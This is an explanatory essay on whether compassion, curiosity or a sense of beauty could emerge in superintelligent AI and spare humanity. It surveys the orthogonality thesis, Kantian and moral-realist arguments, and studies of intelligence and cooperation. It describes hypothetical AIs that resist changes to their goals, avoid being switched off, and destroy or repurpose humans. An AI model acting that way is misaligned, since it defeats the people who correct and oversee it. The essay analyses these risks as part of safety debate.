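# Could compassion or a sense of beauty emerge in superintelligent AI and protect humanity?

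## What is being hoped for, and what would it take to work?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Most writing on how people could live safely alongside one is about how developers might control it by shaping its aims, checking them, or shutting it down. But some people think a mind that intelligent would come to care about humans, or find them beautiful or interesting, and so would spare them without anyone forcing it to.

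*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the common versions of this hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligence built any time soon to kill everyone, collected them in order to argue against them. One version is that a smart enough AI would be conscious, so it would care about pain and pleasure, and it would understand the suffering of others so well that it could not help caring about that too. Another is that it would value novelty, because nothing truly intelligent stays in a rut. A third is that it would value beauty, because a sense of beauty is useful to humans, as when mathematicians follow elegance to new results. A fourth is that it would value fairness, because a cheat gets a bad name and loses trading partners.

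### Who holds these hopes

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce argues that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence could not wantonly hurt any creature, because a mind that represented someone's pain completely would have to feel it. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel on their own bodies the touch they see on someone else's. He argues that the superintelligence would have something like this for every feeling of every creature. Pearce acknowledges that some sociopaths score well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but he replies that they don't know it well enough, and that indifference to others is a gap in one's knowledge of the world. The blog Qualia Computing published an excerpt from the chapter as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019).

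But Pearce does not think the argument covers ordinary computers. Writing on HedWeb about a 2025 talk, Pearce called language models zombies, meaning that they have no experiences, while allowing that this view could be a catastrophic mistake. (A language model is an AI that developers train first to predict text, mostly human writing, and then to behave in chosen ways.) Pearce thinks a zombie machine can neither know nor care what it does to anyone, so this version of the argument gives no reassurance about the AIs that companies are building.

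Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, has a milder version that does apply to them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he suggested that humans feel some empathy for animals because the brain models other creatures with the same circuit it uses to model itself, which is the most efficient way to do it. Sutskever expects advanced AI to be sentient, so he thinks it may be easier to build one that cares about all sentient life than one that cares about humans alone.

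The best-known argument from beauty belongs to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped invent some of the neural networks behind modern AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject the argument, retell it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*. In their retelling, simple explanations are more often correct, and people often find simple things beautiful. A symmetrical face, for instance, takes less information to describe because its right half is the left half flipped. So an AI with one overriding goal, to find simple explanations for everything it has seen, would have some taste for both science and art. Because humans produce both, the AI would see them as natural allies.

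Schmidhuber also expects AIs to find humans interesting. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he attributed this to "artificial curiosity", a drive to investigate whatever the machine does not yet understand, including human civilisation. In a November 2025 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Elon Musk combined beauty and curiosity, promising "a great future" if AI values both, along with truth.

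### Compassion, empathy and aesthetic sense

"Caring" covers several different things, and psychologists have had trouble separating them too. Strauss, Lever Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *What is Compassion and How Can We Measure it?*, went through the competing definitions of compassion because the field had no agreed one. They proposed five elements:

1. recognising suffering;
2. understanding that suffering is universal in human experience;
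3. feeling empathy for the person who suffers;
4. tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that this arouses, so as to stay open to the person;
5. acting, or having the motivation to act, to relieve the suffering.

Gu, Cavanagh and colleagues (2017) tested this list in *An empirical examination of the factor structure of compassion* and found that tolerating discomfort may not be a core part of compassion. *Mind full of kindness*, a later article on compassion, classes recognising suffering and understanding its universality as cognitive, feeling and tolerating as affective, and the urge to help as motivational. Intelligence alone could plausibly supply the cognitive elements, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at spotting suffering. The main question is whether it would want to relieve that suffering. For thinking about AI, compassion therefore comes down to recognising another's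 suffering and having a motive to relieve it. A machine with both would try to help people even if it felt nothing.

Empathy divides in a similar way. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another being feels, whether or not one cares, and affective empathy is being moved by it. A con artist needs a lot of cognitive empathy and probably does better without the affective kind. Strauss and colleagues distinguish both from compassion because people can empathise with joy or anger, where there is nothing to relieve, and because empathy need not include a wish to help. Pity need not include that wish either, and kindness may have nothing to do with suffering, as when someone remembers a birthday. In these terms, the argument from pain is that enough cognitive empathy brings affective empathy, which in turn brings the motive to help.

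An aesthetic sense is a disposition to value things for their beauty, elegance or interest, apart from their use. Schmidhuber's taste for simplicity would count, and so would curiosity when an agent pursues it for its own sake. Compassion is concern for how another being's life is going, whereas an aesthetic sense responds to the being's qualities and can be completely satisfied by something unhappy or dead, such as a pinned butterfly in a collection.

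### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal, as filing a tax return is for most people. The argument from fairness gives the AI only an instrumental goal, since the AI deals honestly because a bad reputation would get in the way of its other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against relying on this kind of motive. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop as soon as it expects to get more of what it wants by destroying its partners, and a superintelligence might well reach that position. Compassion or a love of beauty has to be among the AI's final goals to protect people who are no longer useful to it.

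Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard statement of the view that a superintelligence could have final goals that have nothing to do with people. He writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, including counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi forever. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. There are a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

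This claim is narrower than it may sound. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, such as respect for humans. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, states it as the claim that for a given goal, at least one possible agent pursues it. This allows for kind agents too, and it makes no claim about every design or every way of constructing agents. According to Arbital, two practical points depend on the thesis: people can build a nice AI, and if they try and get it wrong, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice.

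The likelihood of each combination of intelligence and goal remains an open question. Jessica Taylor, writing on the Alignment Forum, finds the words "could in principle" in Bostrom's thesis ambiguous, because an agent with an odd combination may exist in the mathematical sense while other combinations are far more natural and common. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two easily confused claims, that very few combinations are impossible and that all combinations are about equally likely. Bostrom's wording supports only the first.

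So if the thesis is true, which some philosophers dispute, it rules out the most ambitious hope, that any sufficiently intelligent mind must end up caring. It leaves open the more modest hope that the way companies now train AI tends to produce minds that care. Developers get the kind of mind their training method tends to produce, rather than a random pick from all possible minds, so we need evidence about the method to know what kind that is.

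### Emergent and designed concern

Concern is emergent if it appears as a by-product of intelligence or training, and designed if developers set out to produce it. They might do so through their choice of training text or through the reward function, the rule that scores a learning system's behaviour and so shapes its goals. Pearce's argument is about emergent concern. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was talking about designed concern when he told the journalist Hejuan Zhao (2025) that future superintelligence should care for humans as a mother cares for her infant.

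Other hopes combine deliberate design with emergence. Schmidhuber would have developers give the AI a drive to find simple explanations, and expects that drive to make it protective of humans without further design. Sutskever calls human empathy for animals "an emergent property", but he wants companies to aim deliberately for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", and accepts that someone still has to work out how.

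The distinction matters because evidence for one route is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. If developers train an AI to be kind, that does not show that kindness emerges from intelligence on its own. And if kindness does not emerge on its own, developers might still be able to design it in. Even Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle hold any number of human-like values if designers knew how to build one that did, but they think developers who race ahead are extremely unlikely to get there by luck. Bostrom similarly argues that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, though one that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build.

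In practice, designed and emergent concern are hard to separate. Developers choose what to reward, but they do not directly write the AI's wants, so trying to design concern can produce wants that nobody designed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting wants to be "only tangentially related" to what the training was for.

### Five conditions

Suppose the hope is right about some future AI. For its concern to work as a safeguard, five things have to be true.

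1. The concern has to arise. The AI must have it as a final goal. A detailed understanding of how caring people behave, or a good imitation of them, is not enough.

2. Humans have to be its object. An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare it counts, and humans might be outside that circle or take up very little of it. Pearce says plainly that a benevolent superintelligence need not be especially friendly to humans, and finds it unclear why one would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on walking the Earth in their current form. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, raised a related worry with Sutskever: most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them, so an AI that cares about sentient beings in general will be caring mostly about other AIs. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life was possibly not the best criterion.

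3. It has to survive further learning and self-modification. Here the hope gets some help from goal preservation, an agent's tendency to resist changes to its final goals because by its present goals the change looks bad. Bostrom's reasoning gives a compassionate AI grounds to stay compassionate. It gives an indifferent AI the same grounds to stay indifferent. There are exceptions, and one is awkward for the hope: an agent may discard part of its goals if that part costs a lot to store and hardly ever affects a decision.

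4. It has to be strong enough against the AI's other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, purely for illustration, an AI that wants 200 different things and adds them all up into a score. If the welfare of humans were one of the 200, it would have to outweigh whatever the other 199 could gain from the same land, energy and matter.

5. It has to lead to a life people would want. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that values its own history and so preserves human brains in amber, or keeps a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged. Kinder motives can go wrong here too. Pearce's superintelligence could not wantonly hurt anyone, but might rebuild a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". Sutskever worries that a sufficiently powerful system that cared for sentient life "in a very single-minded way"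 might produce results people would not like.

All five have to hold, so the overall odds can be poor even if each one is likely. If each had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the safeguard would have about a one in three chance of working for a single AI. Sutskever expects several very powerful systems to appear at roughly the same time, and thinks things could go well, "at least for quite some time", if the first several of them care.

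Even if AIs become interested in humans, that interest may not last. Schmidhuber predicted in The Hindu that AIs will be fascinated by humans, but only as long as the AIs do not understand life and civilisation. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained that anybody loses interest in things they understand. He expects the AIs to then become more interested in each other and move out into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight.

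The Hindu's interviewer asked whether humans could then go extinct, as the Neanderthals did. Schmidhuber said no, arguing that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them, and there are still lots of frogs. In the same answer, he granted that humans have exterminated a lot of species by accident. By this stage in his argument, the AIs have already lost interest in people, so human safety depends on the AIs being far away and wanting nothing that people need.

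## Does greater intelligence lead a mind to moral concern?

The easiest way for a superintelligence to come to care about people would be for moral concern to develop with greater intelligence. Many people find this plausible because cruelty often looks like a failure of understanding, and reflection has led people to give up cruel practices before. If the same is true of minds in general, making an AI more intelligent also makes it safer.

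### The case that reason leads to concern

The disagreement goes back to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, explains how their positions apply to AI. For Hume, beliefs are supposed to fit the world and should change when they don't, but desires are not supposed to fit anything. An agent can therefore learn how to get what it wants, but it can't learn from any fact that it wants the wrong thing. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so knowledge should correct desires as well as beliefs, and the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge.

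The Kantian argument is roughly that to act for a reason is to treat something as counting in favour of the action, and that a reason that counts for one agent must count for any other agent in the same position. An agent that treats its own goals as mattering and everyone else's as worthless is therefore inconsistent, and a superintelligence should be very good at noticing inconsistencies.

If this is right, and a mind has to be coherent to be intelligent, then every superintelligence would be ethical, as the philosopher Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He is looking for grounds for optimism, but he doesn't rest his case on this argument because of an objection from Allan Gibbard. It seems possible to imagine a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible, and who could even agree that everyone else has just as good a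 reason to cause it. Consistency requires a mind's goals to fit together, and cruel goals can meet that requirement.

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives a more historical version of the idea. Humans inherited altruism toward their relatives and allies, and then they learned to reason. People who defend their conduct to a group have to offer reasons that the others could accept, and "because it benefits me" is not one. Once they argue this way, it becomes hard to justify limiting those reasons to their own tribe, nation or species, so the moral circle grows.

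Singer's account of human moral progress is attractive, but his reasoners start out caring about somebody, and they need each other's approval. Reasoning extends a concern they already have. An AI that began with no concern for anyone would have nothing to extend, and a superintelligence might not need anybody's approval.

Another version relies on moral truth. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) lists three conditions it requires. Moral realism must be correct, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover these truths. And knowing them must make the agent act on them, which is a strong form of moral internalism. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but doesn't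 think anyone can rule it out.

In a 2020 survey cited by Dung in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, about 65 percent of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal.

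### Can an AI think about everything except its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon try to make their case without assuming moral realism. They claim that the usual argument for AI risk depends on two different meanings of "intelligence". General intelligence, which humans have, includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a given goal. They accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, but they don't see how an AI with only instrumental intelligence could threaten humanity.

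Müller and Cannon give the example of a chess program. An ordinary one plays better than any human and threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that more computing power would improve its play, that it needs electricity, and that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can reason this far beyond the game should stop just before it asks whether winning at chess is important, and they write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

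They illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI risk suppose that this program could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but seem to suppose that it could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Humans often have thoughts of the second kind, and sometimes change their goals as a result. An adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

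This is a good challenge. It would be odd if a superintelligence were incapable of a thought that occurs to most teenagers.

Häggström replies that a superintelligence could have the thought, but that Müller and Cannon conflate two senses of "accessible", being able to consider whether a statement is true and being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything a human can. But more intelligence makes some conclusions less accessible, such as that the moon is green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid believing falsehoods.

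Whether the Go program would agree that "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" depends on what "utility" means. If it means progress towards the program's own goal, the statement is false, because killing everyone has no effect on the number of games won when everything else is equal. If it means the world's total pleasure minus its suffering, the statement may well be true, and the program could work that out. Häggström expects the program to respond with something like "Yes, but so what".

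### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung makes the same point about the orthogonality thesis. The thesis concerns intelligence and final goals, and it is compatible with a superintelligence being the best moral philosopher ever. Such an AI could write excellent ethics papers and correctly answer any question about what it ought to do, but still have no interest in doing it. Similarly, a historian of astrology can cast a correct horoscope without acting on it.

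Internalists might object that nobody knows an act is wrong without feeling some pull against doing it. Dung thinks this objection misunderstands internalism. The standard test case is the amoralist, someone who talks sensibly about morality but is completely unmoved by it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually accept that amoralists could exist, but deny that one who says "killing is wrong" is making a genuine moral judgement, because they think the amoralist doesn't fully mean the words. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not been sincere, which Dung writes "is not comforting."

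This is a convincing reply to anyone who hopes to derive safety from the definition of a moral judgement. A Kantian can still make the stronger claim that some insight really does change what an agent wants, and that a mind without it has missed a fact. But the Kantian then has to show that missing this fact would make a mind with the wrong goals worse at some task. Otherwise, the mind could be superintelligent without the insight.

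A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, offers a thought experiment that makes an indifferent AI easier to imagine. Suppose you learn that you are in a simulation and that the people around you are unconscious characters in it. The real people, including your children, are in secret prisons. If white wins a certain game of Go, they go free, but if black wins, their captors will torture them for ever. You would bribe the person playing black, and you would do almost anything to stop someone switching you off. If someone told you that honourable play is better than bribery, you would understand them but offer the bribe anyway. The commenter says that an AI that cared only about Go would have the same attitude without the strange beliefs.

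### The goal-preservation argument

The Go program could still consider changing its goal. The best argument that it would decide against a change is goal preservation. Yudkowsky and Soares work through this argument in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, using an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. They imagine someone trying to persuade this AI to start pursuing happiness.

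1. The AI chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most titanium cubes. Changing its own goals is an action, so it judges the proposal in the same way.
2. It imagines its future self accurately. That future self would be happy, would be glad of the change and would never want to go back.
3. It also predicts that its future self would spend some resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes.
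4. So the change would mean fewer cubes, and the AI turns it down.

Greater intelligence makes the predictions in the second and third steps more accurate but doesn't change the standard the AI uses in the fourth. The same argument applies with compassion in place of happiness. The AI could understand exactly what it would be like to care about people, and predict that a caring version of itself would leave some titanium in the ground for their sake.

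Yudkowsky and Soares reverse the example to show why the future self's approval doesn't help. They imagine an alien offering you a pill that would make you obsessed with titanium cubes. After taking it, you would beg not to be changed back, but that's no reason to take it, and most people would find the suggestion crazy. The AI is in the same position when someone offers it compassion.

Häggström defended this reasoning against the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, and then do that". But he later conceded that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a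 stable final goal such as making paperclips. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, a superintelligence can't.

In some cases, an AI would also change its goal because doing so serves the goal it already has. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, and offers a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if it obeys. The maximiser rewrites itself because this leads to more paperclips. People could not rely on this method, because they would need to be able to threaten or outbid a superintelligence.

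### Vague, conflicting and unfinished goals

The argument is very strong for an AI with a single, precise goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real AI to have one. They say AIs can have messy goals that conflict and change over time, including goals about which goals to have. Such an AI may have no settled standard for rejecting a proposed change to its goals.

Petersen's argument for ethical superintelligence begins here. He points out that even the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves almost everything open. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at once, or clips that nobody can ever use because all the paper and all the people have gone into making more of them. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

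Learning a final goal is a strange idea, though. If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, then that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. But people do seem to learn better final goals, as Ebenezer Scrooge did when he came to value warm company over money. Petersen argues that people do this by using coherence as their standard. They adjust their beliefs, plans and half-formed goals until these fit together, and any of them can be revised.

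To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen borrows a character from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays, though she minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. He concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

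Software can be copied, split and merged, so there may be no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate AI descended from it. Petersen thinks a coherent AI would therefore treat all its successors as continuing one shared project. It would also recognize that it is a successor to the humans who designed it, and would consider why they wanted paperclips. The designers' goals are in turn connected to other people's. An AI that tried to find a coherent set of goals among all of these would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

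The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to predecessors. An AI has a reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they will then help to achieve them, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Humans know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and many of them use contraception without feeling any incoherence. An AI could also make a vague goal precise in many ways, including whichever is easiest to satisfy, and coherence alone doesn't favour a definition of "paperclip" that requires it to be useful.

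Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He accepted that his argument would not cover a goal simple enough to specify completely. If someone defined a prototype paperclip down to its alloy and dimensions, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble". Four years later, in *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still listed how an intelligent system could learn its final values among the philosophical problems facing this approach to safety.

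An AI with unfinished goals might not become ethical. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures the AI's goals as moving through a space of possible goals while it reflects. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There could also be a limited number of places to settle, in which case the AI's final goals would depend on its initial ones.

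A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist, who could both become more and more intelligent without ever switching sides, because their loyalties come from history, not logic. Other combinations of beliefs and habits might prove inconsistent under scrutiny. Someone who believes that every creature counts equally but eats meat may eventually have to give up one or the other.

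This middle picture seems the most plausible for the messy AIs that companies are likely to build. Reflection could change their goals a great deal and could make some of them kinder, but the result would depend on what the AI cared about beforehand, which comes from training. Dung notes that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for some behaviours and not others, can make a system extremely good at pursuing almost any reward. Video-game AIs, for instance, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could teach all of a superintelligence's skills using an arbitrary reward. If they couldn't, some goals would be easier to combine with great intelligence than others, though nobody has shown that the easier ones would be kind.

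### Moral truths that leave people out

Even if the Kantians are right, and a superintelligence discovers what is truly good and acts on it, humans might not survive. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, so the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so the AI would have reason to convert them too.

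Bostrom suggested a compromise in case people get to choose. They would keep a small reserve, perhaps the Milky Way, and the other hundred billion galaxies in the accessible universe would become hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. But people could set these terms only if they could choose the AI's values. If intelligence leads all minds to the same morality, they can't, and the AI would create the reserve only if the true morality allowed it.

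Müller and Cannon also acknowledge the problem. They say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to that conclusion, though they don't advocate it themselves. The essay from Oxford University Press suggests that the natural expectation that an AI's true values would be friendly to humans may reflect our own human point of view. A superintelligence might find some cosmic purpose in which people play no part, and reluctantly set them aside. The essay also suggests that an attempt to build a friendly AI could backfire. To look after people reliably, the AI would have to understand goals and experiences from the inside, and a mind capable of that might reason its way to values of its own, whereas a simpler machine would keep doing whatever it was doing.

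Competition between AIs would be a further difficulty. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. An agent that follows the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one that follows "don't get caught", and companies under pressure will tend to pick whichever gets better results. If reasoning did make some AIs scrupulous, businesses could replace them for that reason.

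### Are more intelligent people kinder?

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds with a long record, so it's reasonable to look at whether smarter people care more about others. In *Solace*, Alan D. Thompson (2025), an AI consultant who used to chair Mensa's international committee for gifted families, collects a century of research on gifted children and concludes that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". In Lewis Terman's 1925 study of more than 1,500 such children, the average nine-year-old scored as well on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability as children normally do at fourteen.

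He also cites Miraca Gross, who studied exceptionally gifted children in Australia and gave them the Defining Issues Test. Test-takers read about a moral dilemma and judge which considerations matter most. They score higher if they favour general principles over self-interest or obedience to rules. According to Thompson, the average is 28.7 for high-school students and 44.1 for university students. Two of Gross's children, with IQs of 163 and 170, scored 48 and 50.

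Those are remarkable scores for children. But the test measures how people reason about dilemmas, so a highly intelligent amoralist should get an excellent score by working out which considerations a principled person would pick. Gross did report that the young people were concerned about equity and social justice, which is more relevant, though it is easier to express concern than to act on it.

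Thompson discusses one exception at length, Ted Kaczynski, who had an IQ of 167 and killed people with mail bombs. Thompson blames trauma, especially a hospital stay when Kaczynski was nine months old, and argues that language models should be safer because they don't suffer as humans do. But if a hospital stay in infancy can leave an intelligent person without kindness, then kindness must depend on something besides intelligence, such as early affection. An AI has no such infancy, so it might avoid this kind of trauma but also miss whatever early affection normally provides.

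Economists have better evidence about conduct. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran a series of experiments with 792 university students. In the main one, they tested the students' intelligence and then, on another day, had higher and lower scorers play games for money in separate groups. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players secretly chooses whether to cooperate or defect:

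| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 48, partner gets 48 | You get 12, partner gets 50 |
| **You defect** | You get 50, partner gets 12 | You get 25, partner gets 25 |

After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner in the first round and faced defection from then on could expect 125.

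The two groups began by cooperating at similar rates, but the rates diverged over the session until the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the low scorers about 40 percent. This difference would be good news if it came from kindness.

The higher scorers' extra cooperation doesn't seem to have come from kindness. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and the groups gave similar answers. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. They concluded that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators". The groups also didn't really differ in the stag hunt, a game where a player has nothing to gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The lower scorers had trouble passing up two extra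 points now for a larger gain later, and they more often defected just after both players had cooperated. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and is much closer to kindness than intelligence is, also raised cooperation, but only for a while.

Proto and colleagues' results were more encouraging when they mixed the groups. The more intelligent players cooperated more than the others, and they do not seem to have exploited them, since everyone's earnings rose and eventually converged. But the players didn't know who their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) used the same payoffs but told some players roughly how their test scores compared with their partner's. The more intelligent players then cooperated less, and their partners more often got the 12 points given to a player who cooperates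 and is betrayed. The researchers' explanation is that the stronger players did not trust the weaker ones to play well. Like those stronger players, a superintelligence would know that it was dealing with weaker ones.

Even if intelligent people turned out to be kinder, it would be hard to draw conclusions about AI. Intelligence might produce concern for others, or it might just help people act on the concern they already have, by noticing who needs help and working out what to do. Both would produce the same correlation among humans, because nearly all humans have some concern to begin with. Only the first would give any reason to expect a mind that started without concern to develop it.

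People who lack that concern are a better test, and the philosopher Peter Railton finds some support for the optimists in research on psychopaths. According to Dung, Railton points to psychopaths' cognitive deficits and suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, an AI that couldn't respond to moral features might have trouble becoming generally intelligent. But some psychopaths are highly intelligent, so the connection can't be strict even in humans, and an AI could learn about the world very differently from a child.

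Yudkowsky and Soares accept that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from If Anyone Builds It, they explain this by distinguishing what someone wants from what they want to want. A person who loses their temper may also want to be more patient, and learning and reflection help them become more patient. An AI could have both kinds of wants, and its goals could shift as it got smarter. But they expect training to make both kinds strange, so they see no reason for the shift to resemble a person growing up. In their view, growing kinder with wisdom is a fact about humans, who started with a mammal's social instincts.

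## Why do mammals care for others, and what does that care depend on?

The idea that human morality grew out of animal instincts goes back at least to Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin thought that other social animals have the beginnings of morality, such as affection between parents and young, pleasure in company and some sympathy for companions. He thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once it became about as intelligent as a human.

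Darwin argued that this would happen because some desires last longer than others. Hunger and the wish for revenge are strong but brief, and hard to recall vividly afterwards, whereas the wish for company and approval is nearly always present. An animal that can remember and reflect will keep comparing the two. Swallows, for example, sometimes migrate in autumn and leave their late chicks to die in the nest, because the urge to migrate overpowers the urge to feed them. Darwin wrote that a mother swallow with a human's memory would feel agonies of remorse once she had arrived and the urge to migrate had faded.

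Intelligence is important in this theory, but the swallow would feel remorse only because she already had a maternal instinct. A bird without that instinct could remember the chicks just as clearly and not mind. In an 1871 letter to the writer John Morley, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin called intellectual activity "the secondary basis of conscience" and explained that by "secondary" he meant it developed later.

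Darwin also denied that every intelligent social animal would arrive at human morality. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely want a milder way to control population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls.

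Sidgwick could have answered that most societies now condemn infanticide, partly because argument changed people's minds. But those people already loved children. And if AIs developed a conscience by living and working with each other, their duties might suit a society of AIs, in which humans could be in the position of the drones.

### Hamilton's rule

An animal that gives food away has less for itself, so it isn't obvious why genes for giving should spread. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the standard answer in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help another can spread if

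*r* × *B* > *C*

where *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, *C* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of the gene.

A mother and child have a relatedness of 0.5, because a child gets half its genes from her. Suppose that a mother who guards her child has 0.4 fewer future offspring on average, and that the child has one more offspring of its own as a result. Then *r* × *B* is 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so a gene for guarding can spread. If she had 0.6 fewer offspring, the gene would die out. First cousins have a relatedness of one eighth, so a gene for helping them can spread only if the cousin gains more than eight times as many offspring as the helper loses.

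For an unrelated stranger, *r* is zero, so kin selection can't favor a rescue that leaves the rescuer with even slightly fewer children, however many more the stranger has as a result. Helping strangers therefore needs a different explanation. *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* mentions one, reciprocity, in which the helper gets something back later. But reciprocity only works while the other party has something to give, and Bostrom warned that a cooperative AI might stop needing anything from its partners once it became superintelligent.

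Hamilton's rule explains why helping evolved, but it doesn't describe what the animal wants. A human mother doesn't calculate relatedness before she picks up a crying baby. She wants the baby to be all right, and this is a final goal even though it evolved because it spread her genes. Her feelings respond to cues that usually come from her own child but can also come from someone else's. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (2001) explains that newborn primates can't wander off to the wrong mother, so primate mothers, unlike sheep, never needed to bond with their babies immediately after birth. They readily accept an unrelated infant that someone has swapped for their own. People likewise adopt children and love them.

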